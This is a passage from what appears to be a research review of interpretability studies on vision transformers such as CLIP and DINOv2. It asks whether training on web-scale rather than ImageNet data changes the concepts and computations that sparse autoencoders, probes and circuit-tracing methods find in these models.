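Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP with DINOv2 by fitting a separate dictionary to each model on ImageNet-1k. One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They found similar features for Germany and the United States. Another CLIP feature responded to car accidents and crashed planes, in both cartoons and photographs.

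Stevens and colleagues then looked for counterparts in DINOv2 to CLIP's features for Brazil and crashes. For each concept, they found the DINOv2 feature that responded most to the same pictures and checked which ImageNet photographs activated it most. For Brazil, those photographs showed lamps. The closest feature for crashes did not respond to all the examples, and its top photographs did not show crashes. The researchers conclude that training on language gives CLIP abstract concepts that purely visual training does not provide.

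The explanation is plausible, since a caption can link a flag and a beach that look nothing alike. But CLIP was also trained on different images from DINOv2, and on 400 million of them rather than 142 million. The comparison includes no model trained on ImageNet, so it can't show what either model gained from a larger dataset. The search also only started from striking CLIP features and looked for them in DINOv2. A search that started from DINOv2's features, such as those for perspective lines, might have found some that CLIP lacks.

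### Clusters in four Base models

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* and *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) both include at least one ImageNet-trained model in their comparisons. *Beyond Scalars* compares four ViT-B/16 models, three trained on ImageNet-1k (a supervised model, DINO and MAE) and CLIP. It uses clusters instead of an SAE, because a concept may not correspond to a single direction. The method compresses the tokens to fewer dimensions, groups those that lie close together, and treats each group as a concept.

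The method compares two models by counting the pairs of tokens that both models group together or both keep apart. For example, suppose a zebra and a truck are each photographed by day and at dusk. If one model groups the four pictures by object and the other by light, they agree on only two of the six pairs (the zebra by day with the truck at dusk, and the reverse), which both keep apart. Their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. The full method also allows a token to belong partly to several groups.

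Vielhaben and colleagues found that models trained with more supervision had less semantic structure in their representations. The three ImageNet models were trained on the same images, so any differences between them must come from the objective or the training recipe. CLIP differs from them in both objective and data, so its place in the trend is weak evidence about the effect of data scale.

### What different tasks use in DINOv2

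The largest dictionary in these studies covers only DINOv2. For *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted 32,000 features to the Base model with registers, using 1.4 million ImageNet-1k images and allowing eight active features per token. They then trained linear classifiers on DINOv2's tokens for three tasks. They calculated a feature's importance for a task by multiplying its average activation by the weight the classifier effectively gives to its direction.

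Object classification used the widest range of features. For several classes, the top three features included what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" feature. In a picture of a rabbit, for example, this feature is active everywhere except on the rabbit, but removing the rabbit makes it inactive. A researcher who named the feature from its heatmap would wrongly conclude that the model recognises rabbits by their background.

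The top 50 features for segmentation all followed the outlines of objects. Depth estimation used three main families of features, which responded to perspective lines, shadows, and changes between sharp and blurred texture. Hundreds of other features were active only on the registers and responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or lens distortion. Just one feature was active only on the CLS token.

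The perspective features match the ones that Thasarathan and colleagues found in DINOv2 but not in SigLIP or the ImageNet-trained ViT. Because they appear in two differently built dictionaries, they are less likely to be an accident of one SAE. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DINOv2's objective, which rewards consistency between different views of a scene and the prediction of hidden patches. A good test would be to look for perspective features in the original DINO, which was trained on ImageNet. Finding them there would show that they don't require DINOv2's 142 million training images.

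An SAE assumes that each token is a sum of a few features from a long list. Fel and colleagues found that this describes DINOv2 only partly:

- Three features were active across the whole dataset. They encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.
- The features' directions were more alike than random directions would be, and some formed opposite pairs, such as white and black shirts.
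- The patch tokens of a single image varied along only a few dimensions, even after the researchers removed the information about position.

Fel and colleagues propose that a token is instead a sum of several mixtures, each between a few landmarks. A patch might be mostly "rabbit" among animals and mostly "brown" among colours. A simple version of this scheme, with about ten landmarks per image, rebuilt tokens as well as the SAE did. They describe the results as compatible with their proposal but not proof of it, since other mechanisms could produce the same patterns.

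If representations are partly dense, a list of sparse features is incomplete, and it may omit more for some models than for others. The shared dictionary reconstructed 77% of the variance in DINOv2's tokens, but only 61% for SigLIP and 59% for the ImageNet-trained ViT. The comparison therefore omits about two fifths of the variance in the ImageNet model's tokens.

### Concepts that ImageNet rarely shows

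All the dictionaries of DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP described so far, apart from *SPARC*'s, were fitted on ImageNet photographs. An SAE can't learn a feature that is never active on the images used to fit it. The concepts a model gained from web data are the most likely to be rare in ImageNet, so these dictionaries may make web-trained and ImageNet-trained models look more alike than they are.

Some features from SAEs fitted to ImageNet represent concepts beyond its 1,000 labels, including Brazil and the printed word "star". Thasarathan and colleagues also tested their ImageNet-fitted dictionary on images of textures (DTD) and celebrity faces (CelebA).

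| Model | ImageNet | Textures | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| SigLIP | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| ViT trained on ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

*Share of the variance in the tokens that the shared dictionary reconstructs.*

The dictionary carried over fairly well to the new images, and a feature for animals' lower jaws also responded to human ones. The ImageNet-trained ViT's score fell more than DINOv2's or SigLIP's, whereas those two should have fallen the most if using ImageNet photographs had mainly hidden what the web-trained models had learned. However, the score is an average, so it would barely change if the dictionary had no feature for sheet music and one token in a thousand showed it.

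Finding missing concepts would require fitting a second dictionary to the same model on other images and checking which features are new. Chiaburu and colleagues used bird photographs, a 100-class subset of ImageNet and another set of object photographs, but their aim was to evaluate metrics. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of dictionaries fitted to the same vision transformer on ImageNet and on web images.

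### Random seeds, dictionary size and unreliable scores

Fitting an SAE twice to the same model and images gives two different dictionaries. Colin and colleagues found that only about half of the features recur in CLIP and DINOv3, so even comparing CLIP with itself would leave about half of them unmatched. Fel and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by requiring every direction to be an average of real activations, though they rely on earlier work for evidence that this makes dictionaries repeatable.

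In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with an SAE fitted to each model separately. They found a match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) for 38% of features in the ViT, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP. They took the low overlap to mean that joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses. Some of the mismatch could be the usual variation between runs, but they did not fit a second separate SAE to measure that variation.

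Dictionary size also matters. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2 against attributes that people had labelled in images. One attribute may be spread over several features, for example one that responds to stripes and another to bellies, so their method builds a small group of features for each attribute. It repeatedly adds the feature that best covers the remaining examples until the match stops improving. They then check whether the matched features switch on or off as they should between pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly.

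Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the controlled changes, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. Part of the better match is due to chance, because a larger dictionary has more features that could match a label. They correct for this by subtracting the score of an SAE with random weights.

Splitting could also produce false differences between models. If DINOv2's dictionary had split "crash" into three features, a search for a single counterpart to CLIP's crash feature would fail even though DINOv2 encoded the concept. Stevens and colleagues noticed that DINOv2's features each covered some aspect of accidents, such as crumpled metal. They attributed this to DINOv2 itself, but with only a single dictionary, they can't rule out that the SAE did the splitting.

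The usual quality metrics are little help in deciding which SAE dictionary to trust. Klotz and colleagues found that only their own two metrics, among those they evaluated, reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Chiaburu and colleagues found that standard metrics such as reconstruction quality and sparsity, measured on DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT, did not correlate with one another or with their automated naming score, which they had checked in a user study. Two SAEs with equal reconstruction scores can therefore differ in how well their features correspond to concepts, so a difference between two models' dictionaries may come from the SAEs.

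It is safer to conclude that a model has a concept than that it lacks one. If a feature's top images share a property, and the feature responds correctly when someone changes only that property, the model represents the property in some form. A feature may be missing because of the images used to fit the SAE, the random seed, the dictionary size or feature splitting. To test whether DINOv2 lacks a concept of Brazil, researchers could train a linear probe directly on its tokens to separate Brazilian scenes from similar scenes elsewhere. If that probe failed and one trained on CLIP succeeded, the result would be much better evidence that DINOv2 lacks the concept than an unmatched SAE feature is.

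Even a reliable difference between these models would not show the effect of data scale, because the ImageNet-trained and web-trained models in these studies also have different training objectives. A better comparison would be between the two DINOv3 Large models that Raugel and colleagues trained on 10 million and 1.7 billion everyday images. Fitting several SAEs to each model, with different seeds and on images from outside ImageNet, would show whether any concepts added by the larger dataset exceed the variation between SAE runs.

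## Whether the same computations appear in models trained on different data

A computation-level finding is a claim about how a model gets from the concepts it represents to an answer, specifically which components pass which information. Researchers test such a claim by changing the model's activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In a 2024 study, CLIP and DINOv2 solved a visual task in two distinct stages, but the two models pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k did not. The amount of data could explain this, but so could other differences between the models.

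### Equal accuracy with different computations

Suppose two models judge whether two coloured shapes are identical. The first compares the colours and then the shapes. The second has learned each combination, such as "red star", as a single item, and checks whether the same item occurs twice. Both models give the same answers on familiar objects, and a linear probe can read colour and shape from both.

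An intervention can distinguish the two models. Both models are shown a blue star and a red star, and the blue star's colour signal is then replaced with the red star's. The first model should now output "same", while the second should still output "different" because its output depends on the signal for the whole item, which hasn't changed.

### Two tasks about sameness

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) took Base-size vision transformers that had been pre-trained differently and fine-tuned them on two tasks. In the discrimination task, a picture shows two small objects, and the model decides whether they match in both colour and shape. The objects come in 16 colours and 16 shapes, which gives 256 possible objects.

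The matching task uses two pairs of objects. The answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "different" if only one pair matches. The model has to determine whether each pair matches and then compare the two results.

Each task had 6,400 training images. In models with 16-pixel patches, every object lay within exactly four patches, so the researchers knew which tokens belonged to it. They also added random variation to the colours, so a model couldn't succeed by comparing single pixels.

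### Perceptual and relational stages

For each attention head, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of the attention from an object's patches went outside that object. In CLIP, most heads in the first six layers attended mostly within the object. Attention to the other object in the pair peaked around the end of this phase, and in the matching task, attention between the two pairs peaked after that. They call the early phase the perceptual stage and the later one the relational stage.

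Attention weights do not show what information the tokens exchange, so they also ran three interventions on CLIP.

The first experiment swapped a single property between pictures. A search algorithm looked for a part of the token vectors that carries only colour, and another that carries only shape. In the example of the blue and red stars, the researchers would copy the "red" content from an object in another picture into the blue star. The correct answer for that other picture was also "different", so copying its answer would not have changed the model's output. If the model switched to "same", the inserted content must have carried the colour. These swaps worked in the early layers, for colour and shape separately. From layer 5 on (counting from 0), they did no better than chance, and neither did swaps that took the content from the wrong object.

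The second intervention inserted colours and shapes that don't exist in the task. When both objects received the same new vector, made by adding two real ones, CLIP often classified them as the same. Averages of two real vectors worked less well, and random vectors didn't work at all. CLIP can therefore compare objects it wasn't trained on, but only if their vectors resemble real ones.

The third intervention changed an intermediate judgement in the matching task. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect whether a pair matched, then added its "different" direction to the tokens of a matching pair. At layer 5, this reliably changed the final answer, as if the pair no longer matched. In deeper layers the intervention stopped working, although the probe was just as accurate. The final answer apparently no longer depended on the judgement in that form, which probe accuracy alone would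 not have shown.

### Which models have both stages

| Model | Pre-training images | Objective | Two stages in attention | Changing one pair's judgement | Discrimination | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | Match captions | Clear | Works | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | Match views, fill in hidden patches | Yes, less clean | Works | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| Supervised ViT | 14.2 million | Predict labels | Loosely | Works much less well | 97.5 | 89.3 |
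| MAE | 1.28 million | Fill in hidden patches | No | Works much less well | 98.0 | 93.4 |
| DINO | 1.28 million | Match views | No | Works much less well | 95.6 | 87.7 |
| No pre-training | – | – | No | – | 80.5 | 50.1 |

*Results from Lepori and colleagues. The last two columns give accuracy in percent on new pictures, where guessing scores 50.*

The supervised model's 14.2 million images correspond to ImageNet-21k, so the study includes no supervised model trained on ImageNet-1k alone.

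Lepori and colleagues suggest that the two stages result more from the amount of pre-training data than from the objective. The stages become clearer as the datasets grow, and although DINO and DINOv2 have related objectives, only DINOv2 shows the stages. But these two models differ in many ways besides their data, and every other comparison in the table changes both the objective and the dataset.

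The proposed explanation is also doubtful. It relies on Raghu and colleagues' claim that early layers need large datasets to learn local attention, but DINO and MAE also have local heads in their lowest layers. In the fine-tuned versions of these two models, local and global heads were mixed throughout the network. They lack a separation between the two kinds of head, and more data would have to produce that separation by some means other than adding missing local heads.

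Accuracy does not follow the size of the dataset closely either. MAE was pre-trained on less than a tenth as many images as the supervised ViT and showed no visible stages, but it did better on both tasks. A model can therefore reach 93% on the matching task without the computation found in CLIP. The advantage of CLIP and DINOv2 was clearer when the models trained on only 32 of the 256 objects. On new combinations of colour and shape, those two scored 98.3% and 94.7% on the matching task, while the other three pre-trained models scored 84 to 85%.

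A model can show these stages and still fail on new kinds of images. On photorealistic images of objects on a table, CLIP scored 93.9% on the discrimination task without further training. DINOv2 scored 48.0%, about chance, even though its attention still showed two similar stages.

A further experiment produced the two stages without pre-training. The researchers added two terms to the training loss, one rewarding separate representations of colour and shape, and the other rewarding attention within objects first and between them later. Without these terms, the model stayed at chance on the matching task. Either term alone raised test accuracy to at most 54.4%, but both together raised it to 94.1%. This is good evidence that the two stages help. It also shows that a model can learn them from 6,400 pictures if the loss rewards them directly, so large-scale pre-training is not strictly necessary.

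Researchers could test the role of data with little effort, because fine-tuning needs so few images. They could fine-tune the supervised models that Steiner and colleagues trained with equal computation on ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k, and check whether the stages are clearer in the ImageNet-21k models.

### Which patches belong to the same object

To build a representation of an object, a model has to combine the right patches. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether pre-trained models encode which patches belong together. Their probe takes two patch tokens, $x$ and $y$, and estimates the probability that both come from the same object:

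$$p = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ again converts the result to a probability. The probe multiplies the features of one patch by those of the other, much as attention does with queries and keys. A linear probe would add a separate score for each patch, so it couldn't detect whether the two match.

The researchers trained and tested the probe on ADE20K, using its hand-drawn object outlines. A probe that always answered "different object" would be right for 72.6% of the pairs.

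| Model | Best accuracy | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Small | 86.7 | 1.00 |
| DINOv2 Base | 87.5 | 0.82 |
| DINOv2 Large | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2 Giant | 88.8 | 0.77 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3 | 0.13 |

*Accuracy in percent. A depth of 1 is the last layer. Results from Li and colleagues.*

The supervised model did slightly better than CLIP. Li and colleagues list it as an ImageNet-1k model. It may have been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k first, as many of Google's public ViTs were, but even then it would have trained on less than a twentieth as many images as CLIP. This signal therefore does not require web-scale data.

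MAE's low score seems to come from its training objective. If the supervised ViT-L was trained only on ImageNet-1k, the two models had the same training images and size, so the eight-point gap between them must come from the objective or the training recipe.

DINOv2's lead is harder to explain. Its objective includes a loss on individual patches, which could help, but the test conditions also favoured it. DINOv2 received whole images at 518 pixels, a size used in its training. CLIP received the same scenes as separate 224-pixel crops, so each patch had less surrounding context. The table doesn't include the original DINO, which would have shown whether a similar objective gives a strong signal when trained only on ImageNet.

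*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) reports that the probability of recognising two patches as parts of one object falls with the distance between them, then levels off above zero. The pattern held for both DINO and CLIP models, on two datasets and with three kinds of probe. The object-binding signal was also weaker for large objects, and it separated two objects of the same class less reliably than objects of different classes. At least in these respects, models with very different training have the same weaknesses.

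### Whether the model uses the signal

Li and colleagues ran their intervention on a single model, DINOv2 Large, at layer 18. They used the trained probe to isolate the part of each token that encodes which object it belongs to, then shuffled these parts among the patches of an image. Newly trained linear classifiers then scored 28.2 instead of 35.1 at outlining individual objects, and the score for labelling each region by class fell from 44.1 to 39.2. DINOv2's image-level training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675, so the shuffled information had been useful for the model's training task.

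The reverse experiment gave every patch the average signal of its true object. The score for outlining objects rose to 37.0, but the score for labelling regions fell slightly, to 43.6.

Shuffling damages anything else stored in the same directions, so the losses may not be due to object information alone. Shuffling an equally large part of the token in randomly chosen directions would show how much of the damage is specific to those directions. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between object binding and performance on later tasks. They changed activations only in DINOv2, so the supervised ViT and CLIP might encode the signal without using it.

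### Tracing a circuit back from the answer

Lepori and colleagues started with a task and a guess about how a model might solve it, whereas circuit methods search for the computation without such a guess. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a circuit method that uses SAE features from every layer. The paper covers a supervised ViT-B/16, a DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers and a CLIP ViT-B/16. All the SAEs were fitted to ImageNet-1k images.

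For an image of a Granny Smith apple, the method works backwards:

1. It picks the few features in the last layer that contribute most to the score for "Granny Smith".
2. In the layer before, it picks the features that contribute most to that score through the features already chosen.
3. It repeats this step until it reaches the first layer.

The estimated importance of a connection from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is the product of three numbers: how far $u$ is from its usual activation, how strongly $d$ responds to changes in $u$, and how strongly the class score $m$ responds to changes in $d$. In the supervised ViT, the resulting circuit began with features for green, added features for round shapes in layer 6 and round fruit by layer 8, and reached a feature specific to Granny Smith apples in layer 9.

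A circuit is faithful if its features alone can reproduce the model's score. The test sets all other features to their median activation and calculates

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

If the class score is 10 with all features, 2 with none and 9 with the circuit, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%.

| Features in the circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
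|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Traced with ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Traced with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

*Faithfulness in percent, averaged over circuits of different sizes, on 1,500 ImageNet images.*

The method works on all three models, though best on the supervised one. Correcting for noise in the gradients cut the gap between the supervised ViT and CLIP from 22 points to 12, so much of the original gap came from the tracing method. The images were also all from ImageNet. For both reasons, the gap isn't evidence that web-scale training makes computations harder to trace.

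The circuits described in detail come from the supervised ViT. One of them builds a curve detector from line detectors, as earlier researchers had found in the convolutional network GoogLeNet, so the same computation can appear in two very different architectures. The paper does not make this comparison between models trained on different data. The supervised ViT may also have been trained on more than ImageNet-1k, since its ImageNet accuracy of 84.9% is higher than Touvron and colleagues achieved with a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet-1k alone.

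The method also averages each feature over all patches, which makes the circuits small enough to read but discards information about which patch influenced which. The method therefore couldn't distinguish Lepori and colleagues' two stages, which differ in whether information moves within an object or between objects.

### Reading a circuit from the weights

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, aim to describe the connections a model uses in general, rather than only for one image. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which rebuilds the output of every feed-forward layer from features in that layer and all earlier ones. Its weights therefore describe how features in different layers connect, whereas an SAE covers only a single layer.

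Each feature $s$ has vectors that it adds to later layers, and each feature $t$ has a vector that determines what activates it. The connection between them is

$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \times \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

where the sum covers the layers between the two features. If a stripes feature adds (2, 1) in total and a zebra feature responds to (3, 1), the product in brackets is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. If both features are active in a tenth of cases, the connection has a strength of 0.7.

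Chen, Li and Peng describe the resulting circuits as independent of the input. The product in brackets is independent of the input once the transcoder is trained, but the probability depends on the images used to estimate it. The probability is needed because two features can have a large product but almost never be active together.

They checked the circuits for 50 ImageNet classes by fixing the ten most important earlier features at their average activation.

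| | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 60 | 76 | 70 |
| Random features fixed | 66 | 73 | 66 |
| Ten most important features fixed | 22 | 62 | 44 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

The chosen features matter in all three models, but far more in CLIP than in DINO. DINO may spread its computation over more features. The transcoder may also fit DINO less well, because Chen, Li and Peng chose its settings on a CLIP model and reused them for the others.

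The study also compared the three models by adding up all connections between each pair of layers. CLIP had many connections among its deep layers, DINO connected most strongly between shallow and middle layers, and the supervised ViT mostly connected neighbouring layers. The study attributes these differences to the type of supervision. The contrast between DINO and the supervised ViT supports this, since both learned from ImageNet images, but CLIP differs from both in its data as well as its objective. The comparison used only one transcoder per model, so some of the differences could be due to chance in fitting the transcoders. The method also mainly captures the feed-forward layers and reflects attention only indirectly.

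### One circuit across several training sets

None of these studies traces one circuit through models trained on nested subsets of the same image collection. Lepori and colleagues look for the same computation in several models, but each model has a different combination of training data and objective. The circuit search by Żukowska and colleagues has the same limitation, because its two models also differ in objective. The two circuit methods cover both ImageNet-trained and web-trained models, but compare them by faithfulness or by the overall pattern of connections.

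The connection from a graffiti feature to the "freight car" class is a good circuit to start with. Both circuit methods found it in a supervised ViT, and ImageNet pictures of freight cars often show graffiti. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested this kind of shortcut by removing one such feature for each of seven classes. The model became better at telling real examples of a class from pictures that show only the misleading feature (from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect), and its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed.

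A model trained on a larger and more varied collection should rely less on the shortcut, because the collection would presumably contain more freight cars without graffiti and more graffiti on other things. Researchers could test this by training one architecture on growing subsets of a single collection, fitting several SAEs to each model, and removing the graffiti feature from each. If the removal's effect on the "freight car" score shrank as the subsets grew, and the drop was larger than the variation between training runs, that would be direct evidence that the amount of data changes a computation.
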